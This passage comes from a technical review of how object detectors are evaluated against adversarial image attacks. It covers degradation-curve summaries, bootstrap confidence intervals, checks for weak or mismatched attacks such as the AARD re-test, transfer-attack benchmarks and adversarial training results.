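Localisation failures affect CSR, as the first row shows, although Winter and colleagues describe it as independent of them. The formula divides by all marked objects, so a missed object lowers CSR as much as a misnamed one. Only AP-loc differs between the first two attacks. Dividing by the number of objects found would isolate naming errors, giving 6/6 in the first row and 6/10 in the second.

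In Winter and colleagues' tests on YOLOv3, the mislabelling attack EBAD cut CSR by 51.0% and AP-loc by 19.5%, much as one would expect. OSFD, which doesn't target a specific type of error, cut AP-loc by 93.5%, to about 5, and CSR by 70.2%, to about 26. The detector therefore still found and correctly named about a quarter of the objects, and AP-loc could only be so low because many false boxes ranked above the correct ones. The 91.3% fall in mAP wouldn't have revealed this on its own.

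AP-loc also weights the categories differently from mAP. In mAP, a category with ten objects counts as much as one with a thousand. AP-loc merges the categories, so each object counts equally and common categories dominate the score.

### Summarising the curve

Take two invented detectors, A and B. A performs better on clean images:

| Budget ε | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mAP of A | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
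| mAP of B | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| Relative drop of A | 0% | 30% | 60% | 90% | 100% |
| Relative drop of B | 0% | 14% | 33% | 64% | 93% |

The relative drop is the loss divided by clean performance:

relative drop(ε) = (mAP(0) − mAP(ε)) / mAP(0)

The relative drop makes detectors with different clean scores easier to compare, but it can make a poor detector look better than it is. A detector that scores 0.02 with and without an attack has a relative drop of zero, but it is useless. The clean score should therefore always appear beside the relative drop.

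The halving budget is the budget at which AP or mAP reaches half its clean value. It usually falls between two tested budgets, so the evaluator draws a straight line between the scores at those budgets. Half of A's clean score is 0.25, which A reaches between budgets of 1 and 2. A's score drops by 0.15 over that interval and reaches 0.25 after the first 0.10, so its halving budget is 1 + 0.10/0.15, or about 1.7. Half of B's clean score is 0.21, which B reaches between budgets of 2 and 4. Its halving budget is 2 + 2 × 0.07/0.13, or about 3.1.

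The halving budget is in the same unit as the attack, and it doesn't depend on how far the tests continue beyond the halfway point. The spacing of the tested budgets can change it, though. If the evaluator had tested B only at 0, 2 and 8, interpolating in a straight line between 2 and 8 would have given a halving budget of about 3.7. If a detector stays above half its clean score at every tested budget, the evaluator can only state that its halving budget is above the largest one tested.

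The area under the curve uses all the points. The trapezoid rule multiplies the width of each interval by the average of the mAP values at its ends, then adds up the results. For A, the four intervals contribute 0.425, 0.275, 0.25 and 0.10, which makes 1.05. For B, the total is 1.50. Dividing by the largest budget, here 8, gives the average mAP over the range, which is 0.13 for A and 0.19 for B. Scionis and colleagues' AUREC is the classifier equivalent of the area before this division. The normalised area below also divides by clean mAP, so a detector that loses nothing scores 1:

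normalised area = area / (ε_max × mAP(0))

| Summary | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Halving budget | 1.7 | 3.1 |
| Area up to ε = 8 | 1.05 | 1.50 |
| Area up to ε = 1 | 0.425 | 0.390 |
| Normalised area up to ε = 8 | 0.26 | 0.45 |
| Normalised area up to ε = 1 | 0.85 | 0.93 |

B has the larger plain area if the range ends at 8, but A does if it ends at 1. The curves cross at a budget of about 0.9, and the areas are equal if the range ends at about 1.9. Someone who chose the range after seeing the curves could therefore pick the winner. B has the larger normalised area in both ranges, because normalising removes A's advantage on clean images. The plain area over the expected budgets is more relevant for choosing a detector to use, since it reflects how well the detector performs. The normalised area is more useful for studying what makes a detector lose performance.

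The area is also sensitive to gaps between tested budgets. With tests only at 0, 2 and 8, A's area would be 1.30 instead of 1.05, because the straight line from 2 to 8 passes well above A's true score at 4.

Lébé and colleagues measured a similar reversal on KITTI. Their LipSSD detector limits how much its classification scores can change when the image changes slightly, and their SLipSSD has a looser limit. SLipSSD had the higher clean mAP at IoU 0.5, at 80.0 against 76.8. It was still slightly ahead under a vanishing attack with an L2 budget of 1, at 76.3 against 75.9, but at a budget of 3 it fell to 43.2 and LipSSD to 64.9. LipSSD's relative drop was already smaller at a budget of 1, at 1.2% against 4.6%. Both detectors kept more than half their clean mAP at a budget of 3, so their halving budgets were above 3.

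### Averages over several kinds of damage

Another pair of summaries comes from research on bad weather and poor image quality. Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, applied 15 kinds of corruption, such as snow, blur and noise, at five levels each. They define mean performance under corruption (mPC) and relative performance under corruption (rPC) as:

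mPC = (1/N_c) Σ_c (1/N_s) Σ_s P(c, s)

rPC = mPC / P(clean)

P(c, s) is the detector's score under corruption c at severity s, with N_c = 15 corruptions and N_s = 5 severity levels. The score is mAP at IoU 0.5 on PASCAL VOC and the average over ten IoU thresholds on COCO. Michaelis and colleagues rank detectors by mPC, but also ask researchers to report the clean score and rPC, which help show whether a detector is better in general or more resistant to corruption.

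In their COCO results, whether a larger backbone made the detector more robust depends on whether robustness is measured by the absolute loss in score or by the share of the clean score retained (rPC). A Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone scored 36.3 on clean images and 18.2 under corruption. With a larger ResNeXt-101 backbone, it scored 41.3 and 23.4. The loss was about 18 points both times, but rPC rose from 50.2% to 56.6%.

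Both formulas also work for attacks, with attack objectives in place of corruptions and budgets in place of severities. In the invented example, averaging over the four non-zero budgets gives 0.15 for A and 0.205 for B, or 30% and 49% of their clean scores. But a plain average weights every tested budget equally, however close together they are. Adding a budget of 0.5, with linearly interpolated mAP, would raise A's average to 0.205 and B's to 0.242, although the curves and their trapezoid areas would stay the same.

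Averaging over attack objectives is harder to justify. An average over corruptions describes a plausible mix of conditions, since a camera may be exposed to snow on some days and fog on others, but an attacker can choose whichever attack works best. For a worst-case summary, the evaluator should take the lowest mAP among the attacks at each budget, then average over budgets.

### How certain is each point?

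A different set of test images would have given a slightly different curve. The bootstrap estimates this variation from the existing images. From a test set of N images, the evaluator draws N at random with replacement, so some images appear several times and others not at all. The evaluator computes the score on the drawn images and repeats the process thousands of times. *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026) defines the percentile interval as the range between two quantiles of the resulting scores. For a 95% interval, these are the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles.

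This requires no new attacks. Boxes are matched to objects separately in each image, so the evaluator can store which boxes are correct and redo only the ranking. The evaluator can't average stored AP values for single images, for the reason the dog example showed. The evaluator also needs to decide in advance how to handle rare categories, because a category that appears in only three images of a large test set is missing from about 5% of the resamples, which leaves its AP undefined.

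*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) used at least 20,000 bootstrap rounds to compute 99.9% confidence intervals for the scores in a detection contest. The winner's mAP was 43.93, with an interval from 42.92 to 45.65. The next two entries scored 40.67 and 40.45, and their intervals overlapped each other almost completely.

However, overlapping intervals don't prove that two detectors are equally good. *Neural Posterior Estimation for Cataloging Astronomical Images from the Legacy Survey* (2025) explains that when two methods are tested on the same data, their separate intervals overstate the uncertainty of the difference. For instance, a resample with many crowded scenes may lower both detectors' scores and leave the gap between them almost unchanged. It is better to score both detectors on each resample and check whether the interval for the difference in their scores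 excludes zero.

The same pairing should hold along the whole curve. *SPARC* (2026), a study of matching images with text, resamples each image together with all its corrupted versions. *Where Grounding Accuracy Lives on the IoU Curve* (2026) computes every point of a curve from the same resample. In an attack evaluation, an image drawn twice would then count twice at every budget, including zero. The evaluator can recalculate the halving budget or area for each resample and get an interval directly from those values.

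Resampling to compute confidence intervals needs to keep similar images together. *RipBench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting dangerous currents in beach videos, resamples its 71 test videos instead of their frames, because models tend to succeed or fail on whole videos. Treating thousands of similar frames as independent would make the intervals far too narrow.

Resampling images also does not capture the variation caused by randomness in training. *RipBench* measures this separately by training some of its models three times with different random seeds, and Görnhardt and colleagues base their 95% intervals on three seeds. Attacks with random starting points add further variation, which the evaluator can measure by repeating the attacks. None of these intervals accounts for the error from an attack that is too weak, which can make the whole curve too high even when the intervals are narrow.

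## How can one tell a robust detector from a weak attack?

A detector's true degradation curve shows the lowest AP that any perturbation within each budget can cause. An attack finds a perturbation within the budget but may miss the most damaging one, so the measured AP is at or above that minimum. The measured curve is therefore an upper bound on robustness, and a stronger attack could lower it.

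Low scores are more informative than high ones. If AP falls to 2 and the perturbations really stay within the budget, the detector is weak at that budget. But the detector may be robust or the attack may be poor if AP stays at 40. Scionis and colleagues likewise note that one can't tell from a classifier's score alone which explanation is right.

### How a weak attack flattens a curve

Take detectors A and B from the invented example in the previous section. Suppose an evaluator attacks A with only two steps of one level each, starting from the clean image. No pixel value can then change by more than 2 levels, even if the budget is 8. If the attack is otherwise as good as before, it does the same damage up to a budget of 2 and no more after that:

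| Budget ε | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mAP of A, full attack | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| mAP of A, two-step attack | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| mAP of B, full attack | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.15 | 0.03 |

The area under A's curve grows from 1.05 to 1.90, which is now larger than B's 1.50. A's normalised area is also larger, at 0.48 against 0.45. A now appears to withstand strong attacks, although only the attack has changed. A's halving budget stays at 1.7 because mAP had already fallen by more than half when the curve went flat. If the attack had stalled earlier, with mAP still above 0.25, the evaluator would have reported a halving budget above 8.

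Attacks can also stall because of gradient masking, in which the gradient misleads the attacker about how to change the image. This can happen by accident. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) describes classifiers trained on voting data that were often so confident in their predictions that the attack's gradients came out as zero because of limited floating-point precision. A modified loss function avoided the problem.

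### A defence that failed against smaller steps

The clearest example in object detection is AARD, also called RobustDet, an SSD-based detector introduced in *Adversarially-Aware Robust Object Detector* (Dong, Wei and Lin, 2022). A small additional network, the discriminator, computes weights from each image for blending several groups of the detector's filters, so the detector can process clean and attacked images differently. AARD scored 75.4 AP50 on clean PASCAL VOC images, close to the undefended detector's 77.5. Under an attack on the classification loss, AARD scored 41.5 and the undefended detector scored 1.8.

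Dong, Wei and Lin realised that an attacker could target AARD's discriminator, so they trained it to be harder to fool. They also tested AARD against several kinds of attack and varied the number of steps from 1 to 20 at a budget of 8. AARD held up well in all these tests.

Li, Chen and Hu (2023), in *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors*, then re-tested it with the released code and parameters. They kept the budget of 8 and the 20 steps, and changed only the step size, from 8 levels to 2. These are the AP50 scores from both papers:

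| Attacked loss | AARD, original test | AARD, re-test | Undefended SSD, original test | Undefended SSD, re-test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean images) | 75.4 | 75.4 | 77.5 | 76.2 |
| Classification | 41.5 | 0.7 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| Localisation | 45.2 | 3.9 | 4.5 | 5.3 |
| Both, weighted by category | 42.4 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 |

In the re-test, AARD did slightly worse than the undefended detector under all three attacks. Li and colleagues concluded that the discriminator worked only on large perturbations and that several small updates could easily get past it.

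The step size limits which images the attack can try. With a budget of 8 and steps of 8, an attack that starts from the clean image can only change a value by −8, 0 or +8. Its first step uses the whole budget, which is the kind of change the discriminator could recognise. Steps of 2 allow nine positions for each value and let the perturbation build up gradually.

An attack can defeat an undefended detector and still be too weak to test a defence. Here, the original attack cut the undefended detector's AP50 to 1.8, almost as low as the 1.3 in the re-test, so this control misleadingly made the attack look strong enough.

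The re-test didn't break every defence. Li and colleagues also attacked three SSD detectors that relied on adversarial training without a discriminator, and these kept between 19.6 and 21.0 AP50 under the classification attack. These scores are well below AARD's original score but far above its re-test score.

A degradation curve might have exposed the problem earlier. If the discriminator missed small perturbations, AARD could have scored lower at a budget of 2 than at 8, which is impossible on a true degradation curve. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, from August 2026, still relies on the original scores when it describes RobustDet as better than two adversarial training methods on both clean and attacked images.

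### When the attack doesn't fit the model

A detector can also look robust because the attack was made for something else. Winter and colleagues tested TOG, the family of attacks by Chow and colleagues, on two implementations of YOLOv3. The version of TOG that doesn't aim for a particular kind of error cut the first implementation's mAP from 78.72 to 1.88 (a 98% drop), but the second's only from 75.84 to 59.47 (22%). The version that makes objects vanish left the first with 17.22 mAP and the second with 66.87.

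Winter and colleagues attribute this gap to the perturbations failing to transfer, even between implementations of the same model, although the scores alone could suggest that the second implementation was much more robust. Their other results support this explanation, because OSFD, an attack they computed on the second implementation itself, cut its mAP to 6.6. An attack therefore isn't white-box just because the source and target models have the same name, and each curve should be labeled with the exact model the attack was computed on.

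AFOG raises a similar problem with image size. In *Adversarial Attention Perturbations for Large Object Detection Transformers*, Yahn, Tekin and colleagues designed the attack to work on detection transformers, which use attention to relate distant parts of an image. With a budget of about 8 levels and ten steps, AFOG lowered the mAP of a DETR detector on COCO from 42.1 to 4.1, and that of a detector with a Swin-L backbone from 56.8 to 7.3.

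In the resizing test from the previous section, Winter and colleagues used PASCAL VOC images and a much larger budget of 30 levels. DETR's mAP fell from 80.3 on clean images to 13.23 on attacked images at the attack's image size, but only to 66.56 when they were resized to the original size. Resizing mixes neighbouring pixel values, which probably disrupts the fine pattern that the attack depends on.

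Both scores are valid upper bounds, but for different systems. The 13.23 applies if the attacker can feed the altered image to the detector at the size used in the attack. The 66.56 applies if the image is resized first, and it may be a loose bound because AFOG didn't account for that resizing. It does not show that DETR resists attacks in general, since OSFD perturbations computed on a Faster R-CNN cut DETR's mAP by 93.4%.

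The choice of attack objective can also make a detector look more robust than it is. Two of the twelve transformers that Yahn and colleagues tested seemed to resist the general version of AFOG fairly well. DETA kept 25.6 of its 62.9 mAP, and AlignDETR kept 18.1 of its 51.4. A version designed to make objects vanish reduced them to 3.7 and 1.6, again in ten steps.

### Checks along the budget axis

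True AP can't rise with the attack budget, so a measured curve that rises needs an explanation. For classifiers, Carlini and colleagues consider an attack probably flawed if its success rate ever falls as the budget grows. *Busting the Paper Ballot* reports a PGD-style attack on one classifier whose success rate did not rise steadily with the budget.

A small rise in mAP between two attack budgets, such as 0.01, could be noise. *Fluently Lying* (Kang and Baek, 2026) found that a detector's clean mAP varied by up to 0.03 between runs because some GPU operations don't give exactly the same result each time. Repeating the measurement shows how large a rise has to be before it needs an explanation.

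The evaluator can also reuse perturbations from smaller budgets, since they stay allowed at larger ones. At a budget of 4, the evaluator scores both the new attacked images and the ones from the budget of 2, then keeps the lower AP. The comparison has to use the whole test set, because choosing the worse version of each image separately may not give the lowest AP. Reusing perturbations tightens the bound and prevents the curve from rising. Because a rise is a warning sign of a weak attack, the evaluator should publish the uncorrected curve too.

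Neither step detects an attack that is equally weak at every budget. A flat curve, such as the one from the two-step attack, also passes because it never rises.

The check also has to use AP, because the number of detections can behave differently. Kang and Baek attacked EMS-YOLO, a detector whose artificial neurons communicate in brief pulses, at three budgets:

| Budget ε | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
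| Detections removed | 75.4% | 72.2% | 29.0% |
| Relative drop in mAP | 59.1% | 81.0% | 92.0% |

Nearly all the boxes left at a budget of 8 were wrong, although the detector seems to recover as the attack grows stronger if one only counts boxes.

Another check is to test a very large budget, where the correct result is known in advance. Carlini and colleagues point out that an L∞ budget of half the pixel range can turn any image solid grey. A grey image contains no information about where the objects are, so a detector's AP should be close to zero. The two-step attack would fail this check because it would still leave detector A with an AP of 0.20.

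*A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian* (2023) describes a classifier defence whose developers claimed that attacks succeeded less than 30% of the time at a budget of 2.0, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. That budget lets an attacker replace the entire image, so such a low success rate suggests that the attacks were weak. A properly designed attack reduced the classifier's accuracy to 0% at a budget of 0.25.

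Passing the large-budget check proves little, though. An attack that easily destroys an image with a budget of 128 levels may still be far weaker than the best attack at 2 levels, where ordinary detectors differ most.

### The number of steps as a second axis

Plotting AP against the number of attack steps at a fixed budget, as researchers do with accuracy for classifiers, shows whether the attack has converged. If AP is still falling at the last tested number of steps, the attack has not converged and the point on the degradation curve is too high. Once AP levels off, more steps of the same kind would change it little.

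The step axis shows how much computation an attacker needs, while the budget axis shows how much change to the image a detector can tolerate. A degradation curve should therefore use the AP reached after convergence at each budget.

A flat line along the step axis is necessary but can mislead. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) re-tests a classifier defence whose developers had reported 48.4% accuracy under attack, at a budget of about 2.5 levels:

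| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| PGD, 50 steps | 20% |
| PGD, 250 steps | 10% |
| PGD, 250 steps, repeated three times | 7% |
| A different kind of attack | 5% |
| The different attack, repeated on the remaining images | 0% |

Running the attack for more than 250 steps made no difference, so a researcher could reasonably have reported 10% accuracy as the converged result. Restarting the attack lowered accuracy slightly, but only a different kind of search showed that the classifier had no robustness at this budget. An attack that has converged has reached its own limit, and the model's true minimum accuracy may be far lower.

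AARD also survived an increase from 1 step to 20, because the step size was wrong throughout. The step size therefore needs its own check. Li and colleagues compared four step sizes, from a tenth of the budget to the whole budget, and found that a quarter of the budget did the most damage, though the best value could differ for another detector.

Extra steps can raise AP slightly. Ten steps of PGD at a budget of 8 cut EMS-YOLO's mAP by 92.0%, to 0.042, while a stronger optimiser with 100 steps cut it by 89.4%, to 0.056. Kang and Baek's attack minimises the sum of the detector's confidence scores rather than mAP, and the stronger version did remove more boxes, 89.0% instead of 29.0%.

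For a classifier, Carlini and colleagues regard an iterative attack that does worse than a single-step one as a likely sign of an error. For a detector, the evaluator should check the attack's loss first. If the loss keeps improving while AP rises, the optimiser is working, but the attack is optimising the wrong objective. If the loss stalls, the attack may have a bug or the gradients may be misleading. In either case, the tightest upper bound on AP under attack is the lowest AP from any run, which is 0.042 for EMS-YOLO.

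Comparing white-box and transfer attacks also helps show whether a detector's gradients are informative. An attacker with full access to a model should do at least as well as one who works on a different model, so if the transfer attack does more damage, gradient masking is a likely reason. Kang and Baek found the opposite for EMS-YOLO, where perturbations from other models had little effect, and took this as one sign that its gradients were informative. The comparison can miss masking when the transfer attack is also weak, as TOG was when transferred between the two versions of YOLOv3.

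These checks take a lot of computation. The seven budgets with ten steps each in the previous section needed about 347,000 gradient computations on PASCAL VOC. Using 100 steps and three random starts would raise that to about 10.4 million. One can reduce this by testing convergence on a few hundred images, at the smallest and largest budgets, and then using the settings that were sufficient there for the full curve.

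### Adapting the attack to the defence

A standard attack can pass every check so far and still fail to exploit the weak point of a particular defence. Researchers therefore also need attacks adapted to each component of the defence. For a detector, this includes any resizing or filtering before the image reaches the network, as the AFOG result shows.

*AdROD* (2026), a recent defence for detectors in self-driving cars, includes two adaptive attacks in its evaluation, one of which targets the defence's selection rule. This is more informative than running only attacks designed before the defence existed. However, an adapted attack covers only the weaknesses its designers thought of. AARD's developers had considered attacks on their discriminator but missed the effect of smaller steps.

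Mathematical guarantees avoid this problem because they bound robustness from below, whatever the attack. If a guarantee and an attack gave similar values, the true curve would lie in the narrow gap between them. For detectors, the gap is still wide. Li and colleagues note that guaranteed methods work only with very small perturbations, so for larger ones researchers have to rely on attacks.

The strongest practical evidence of robustness is probably a failed attempt by other researchers to break the defence, which they can only make if they have access to it. Li and colleagues could re-test AARD because its code and parameters were public. They also suspected that an earlier study of panoptic segmentation, which assigns every pixel to an object or a background region, had overstated the robustness of its defended model. The earlier study's attack had reduced an undefended model's quality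 score to 12.3, while theirs reduced it to 1.5. They couldn't run their attack on the defended model because its developers hadn't released it.

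## What do the measured curves show about detectors?

Undefended detectors lose most of their AP to very small perturbations when the attacker has full access to the model. The effect of a transfer attack varies far more, from almost no damage to nearly total failure, depending on the attack, the detector it was computed on and the detector it was applied to. A defence can raise AP at one budget and lower it at another. Few studies test enough budgets to draw a detailed curve, so much of the evidence is two to four points per detector.

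### Undefended detectors under white-box attack

Görnhardt and colleagues tested their seven attack strengths on a Faster R-CNN that gives each category a codeword from a Hadamard code, where an ordinary detector has one output per category. A Hadamard code is a set of strings of zeros and ones in which any two strings differ in exactly half their positions. The network predicts each position separately, so an attack can push it towards a string that matches no valid mix of categories, and the size of the mismatch serves as an alarm. The code is meant to reveal attacks, and the detector never trains on attacked images, so its AP under attack is essentially that of an undefended model. On clean PASCAL VOC images, it scores 40.4 AP averaged over the ten COCO thresholds, compared with 41.0 for the same detector with ordinary outputs.

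The strengths are the root-mean-square changes defined earlier. They must be in levels out of 255, because a strength of 16 would be impossible on the formula's scale from 0 to 1. The attacks also keep the change to each pixel value within the same limit, so a strength of 4 is comparable to an L∞ budget of 4 levels.

Görnhardt and colleagues ran all four versions of TOG. On PASCAL VOC, the four curves were similar, with AP close to zero at strengths of 4 and above. AP doesn't distinguish missed objects from confident false boxes, so the detector may have failed in different ways under different versions.

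Random noise did damage only above a strength of 2. Above that level, salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, did more damage than Gaussian noise. On BDD100K, a collection of driving scenes, the attacks again lowered AP steadily as their strength increased, though the attack that makes detectors report nonexistent objects did slightly less damage than the others. Noise had no effect on BDD100K up to a strength of 4 and only a slight effect above that.

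The alarm results are another reason to look closely at small budgets. On PASCAL VOC, the alarm perfectly separated attacked images from clean ones at strengths of 4 and above, where AP has already collapsed, for every version of the attack except the vanishing one. An attacker who wants to go unnoticed would therefore have to stay at lower strengths. However, these attacks did not try to fool the alarm, and one that did might go unnoticed at higher strengths.

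Zhang and Wang's ordinary SSD detector had lost almost all its mAP by a budget of 2. So in both studies, the informative part of the curve is below 4 levels, although they used different detectors and IoU thresholds. Earlier studies found that Hadamard codes make classifiers more robust, but Görnhardt and colleagues plot AP under attack only for the detector that uses Hadamard codes, so their curves can't show whether the codes help at small budgets.

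### The floor effect

*SemSegBench & DetecBench* compares far more detectors, with 61 in its detection half. It attacks them with PGD and with BIM, which is similar to PGD but starts from the clean image instead of a random point. Each detector's "reliability measure" is its lowest mAP under these attacks. An L∞ measure with a superscript of 8 and a subscript of 20 is the mAP after 20 steps at a budget of 8 levels. The detection curves described earlier use that budget and up to 20 steps.

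The study is inconsistent about whether detectors that do better on clean images also do better under attack. It reports a weak positive correlation between clean mAP and reliability, but a few paragraphs later it concludes that there is no correlation, and its summary table also gives none. Readers choosing a detector therefore can't tell from this study whether clean mAP is even a weak guide to reliability under attack.

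The test may be inconclusive because of a floor effect, in which an attack is so strong that every model scores near zero and the scores lose information. For example, five detectors had clean mAP scores spanning 16 points, but under Chow and colleagues' attack at 8 levels, their scores spanned only about 2. Real differences in robustness shrink near zero, while random variation between runs and the effects of small weaknesses in the attack may not. The correlation between clean and attacked scores can then vanish even if the more accurate detectors would have resisted a weaker attack better.

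Ratios between detectors' scores are especially misleading when the scores are near zero. Under attack, the best of these five detectors scored six times as high as the worst, but neither would be of any use. Relative drops make the detectors look almost the same, since all five drops are above 96%.

The segmentation half of *SemSegBench & DetecBench* supports this explanation. Segmentation models assign a category to every pixel, and many share backbones with detectors. At an L∞ budget of 8 levels, almost all the segmentation models failed completely, and the study describes the attack as too strong for analysing correlations. Under L2 attacks, which left some models partly working, it found a strong correlation between clean performance and reliability. The change of norm may explain some of this difference, but the same caution about strong attacks probably applies to the detectors.

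Taking the lowest score over many tests can produce a floor effect too. For snow, blur and other image corruptions, the benchmark scores each detector by its lowest mAP across all the corruptions at one severity. Almost every detector failed on a few of them, such as simulated fog and some kinds of motion blur, so all the worst-case scores were very low. These scores did not correlate with reliability under attack, but according to the study, scores this low hardly allow any conclusion. A floor doesn't always hide a relationship, however, because clean mAP still correlated strongly with these scores.

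The few detectors that stood out under attack, including DINO and GLIP, did so only with large backbones. Across all the detectors tested, parameter count correlated moderately with reliability, and transformer backbones did only slightly better than convolutional ones. The benchmark didn't attack all of the best detectors because computing power was limited, which makes a trend at the top of the range even harder to see.

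Comparing halving budgets would avoid the floor, but testing 61 detectors at several budgets each takes a great deal of computation.

### Transfer attacks and the middle of the curve

Transfer attacks are usually weaker than white-box attacks, so they can leave detectors with scores well above zero. Winter and colleagues built a benchmark around them with seven detectors, all trained on COCO and tested on PASCAL VOC at an IoU threshold of 0.5. They chose four attacks that change the whole image:

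- CAA changes the categories of objects and uses the context, such as which objects tend to appear together, to choose the false ones.
- EBAD also mislabels objects. It combines several source models and adjusts the weight of each by querying a further model.
- OSFD distorts the internal features that a detector relies on.
- PhantomSponges adds one fixed perturbation to every image in order to create false boxes.

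They ran CAA at two strengths on all seven detectors. Because they computed it on Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3 together, it is a white-box attack on those two and a transfer attack on the other five:

| Detector | Backbone | Clean mAP | Relative drop, ε = 10 | Relative drop, ε = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN (source) | ResNet-50 | 79.3 | 89.0% | 95.7% |
| YOLOv3 (source) | DarkNet-53 | 75.8 | 83.8% | 92.1% |
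| DETR | ResNet-50 | 80.3 | 23.9% | 54.7% |
| FCOS | ResNet-50 | 78.9 | 17.7% | 41.2% |
| Mask R-CNN | Swin-T | 86.9 | 5.6% | 15.8% |
| YOLOX | CSPNet | 87.5 | 3.8% | 10.6% |
| DINO | Swin-L | 89.6 | 0.7% | 3.8% |

CAA's ε limits the change at each step instead of the total, so its settings of 10 and 30 are not comparable to L∞ budgets of the same size. The largest change to a pixel value averaged about 44 levels at the lower setting and 56 at the higher one, and the L2 norm of the perturbation roughly doubled. The attack therefore became stronger between the two settings, but not three times as strong.

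The two source detectors already scored close to the minimum at the lower attack strength, so the higher strength adds little information about them. DETR and FCOS were in the middle of their curves, where a change in strength makes a large difference. DINO's score stayed close to its clean score, so the attack did too little damage to show where DINO starts to fail.

The curves of DETR and FCOS also cross. DETR is slightly better on clean images, with 80.3 mAP against 78.9 for FCOS. Calculated from the relative drops, DETR has about 61 mAP at the lower setting and 36 at the higher one, compared with about 65 and 46 for FCOS. Their order depends on the attack as well as its strength, since OSFD perturbations computed on YOLOv3 reduce mAP more for FCOS (92.6%) than for DETR (89.5%).

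DINO's measured robustness also depends on the source model. DINO lost 15.4% of its mAP to OSFD perturbations computed on Faster R-CNN, 27.3% to those from YOLOv3 and 40.2% to those from Mask R-CNN. Mask R-CNN was the only source with a backbone from the Swin family of transformers, which DINO also uses. Part of DINO's apparent robustness may therefore come from having few similar source models in the test. Winter and colleagues caution that they never used DINO or YOLOX to compute an attack.

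They conclude that current attacks transfer poorly from convolutional detectors to modern transformer-based ones. Their results support this for DINO, but not for transformers in general. DETR uses a transformer on top of a convolutional backbone, and OSFD perturbations cut its mAP by about 90% or more regardless of the source detector. The benchmark's Mask R-CNN has a transformer backbone, and OSFD perturbations from the two convolutional source detectors cut its mAP by 77.6% and 85.5%. DINO differs from both in several ways, including a larger backbone and a higher clean score, so the benchmark can't show which difference makes it more resistant.

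A detector that resists transfer attacks may still be vulnerable to white-box ones. Yahn and colleagues' AFOG attack, computed directly on a detector with a Swin-L backbone, removed most of its mAP. DINO's nearly flat CAA curve is therefore evidence of robustness only against attackers who don't have access to the model or a closely related one.

Computing time helps explain why transfer curves have so few points. CAA took 84 seconds per image on one graphics processor, EBAD 17 and OSFD 44. Attacking all 4,952 PASCAL VOC test images with CAA therefore takes almost five days for each attack strength. The perturbations can be reused on any number of target detectors, so adding a detector to such a benchmark takes far less computing time than adding a strength.

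### Starting higher or falling more slowly

A defence can change a detector's clean score, where the curve starts, and how quickly the score falls as attacks get stronger. These two effects are easy to confuse if a study reports only one attacked score per detector. Comparing how many points each detector loses from its clean score helps separate them. If two detectors lose the same number of points at a given attack budget, the one with the higher attacked score is ahead because its clean score was higher.

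Ordinary adversarial training lowers a detector's clean accuracy but makes accuracy fall much more slowly as attacks get stronger. In 2023, Li and colleagues measured this on a Faster R-CNN with PASCAL VOC images, using 20-step PGD at an L∞ budget of 8 and the smaller steps that had broken AARD. Training on attacked images lowered clean AP50 from 80.4 to 58.5 but raised AP50 under an attack on the classification loss from 0.1 to 19.0. The undefended detector's AP50 probably fell to near zero well before a budget of 8, so these two points understate how steep its curve is at the beginning.

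Li and colleagues then started with a backbone that had already had adversarial training on ImageNet. Detectors usually start with a backbone trained to classify ordinary ImageNet photographs, and earlier defences introduced attacked images only when training the whole detector. Adversarial training needs a lot of data, and PASCAL VOC has only about 16,500 training images. Li and colleagues next trained the whole detector on attacked detection images, with smaller updates to the backbone that were meant to preserve its robustness. They used a form of adversarial training that needs less computation because it reuses gradients. With a ready-made robust backbone, training the detector took about as much computation as ordinary training.

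| Faster R-CNN, AP50 | Clean | Classification attack | Localisation attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 80.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Adversarial training, ordinary backbone | 58.5 | 19.0 | 40.3 |
| Adversarial training, robust backbone | 69.7 | 32.2 | 51.8 |

The robust backbone raised the score by 11.2 points on clean images, 13.2 under the classification attack and 11.5 under the localisation attack. The classification attack lowered the score by 37.5 points with the robust backbone and 39.5 without it, and the localisation attack lowered it by 17.9 and 18.2 respectively. Most of the improvement under attack therefore comes from the higher clean score. The relative drop under the classification attack fell from 68% to 54%, mainly because a similar loss is a smaller share of a higher clean score. This change overstates how much the curve flattened.

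The backbone also mattered more than the details of the training loss. Li and colleagues tried three losses, one of which balances the object categories. Under the classification attack, the three Faster R-CNN versions scored between 18.2 and 19.1 with the ordinary backbone and between 30.8 and 32.2 with the robust one. With the plain detection loss, SSD improved less, from 20.7 to 25.2. The comparison includes attacked scores at only one budget, so it can't show whether the curves stay roughly parallel at smaller budgets.

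### Training on a mix of strong attacks

Winter and colleagues compared training sets instead of backbones. They retrained YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN on PASCAL VOC images altered by different attacks, then tested each version against the whole set of attacks. Their EBAD results come close to proper degradation curves, because EBAD's ε is a true L∞ limit. These are the mAP values for YOLOv3 at IoU 0.5:

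| Images used for retraining | Clean | EBAD, ε = 10 | EBAD, ε = 30 | EBAD, ε = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 75.8 | 22.0 | 19.3 | 18.1 |
| Clean images | 75.8 | 48.7 | 32.7 | 28.1 |
| EBAD, ε = 10 | 75.4 | 70.1 | 51.8 | 39.3 |
| EBAD, ε = 50 | 68.7 | 70.0 | 68.8 | 66.0 |
| OSFD | 73.5 | 73.6 | 65.2 | 53.5 |
| 75% OSFD, 25% EBAD at ε = 50 | 73.0 | 73.5 | 70.0 | 64.8 |

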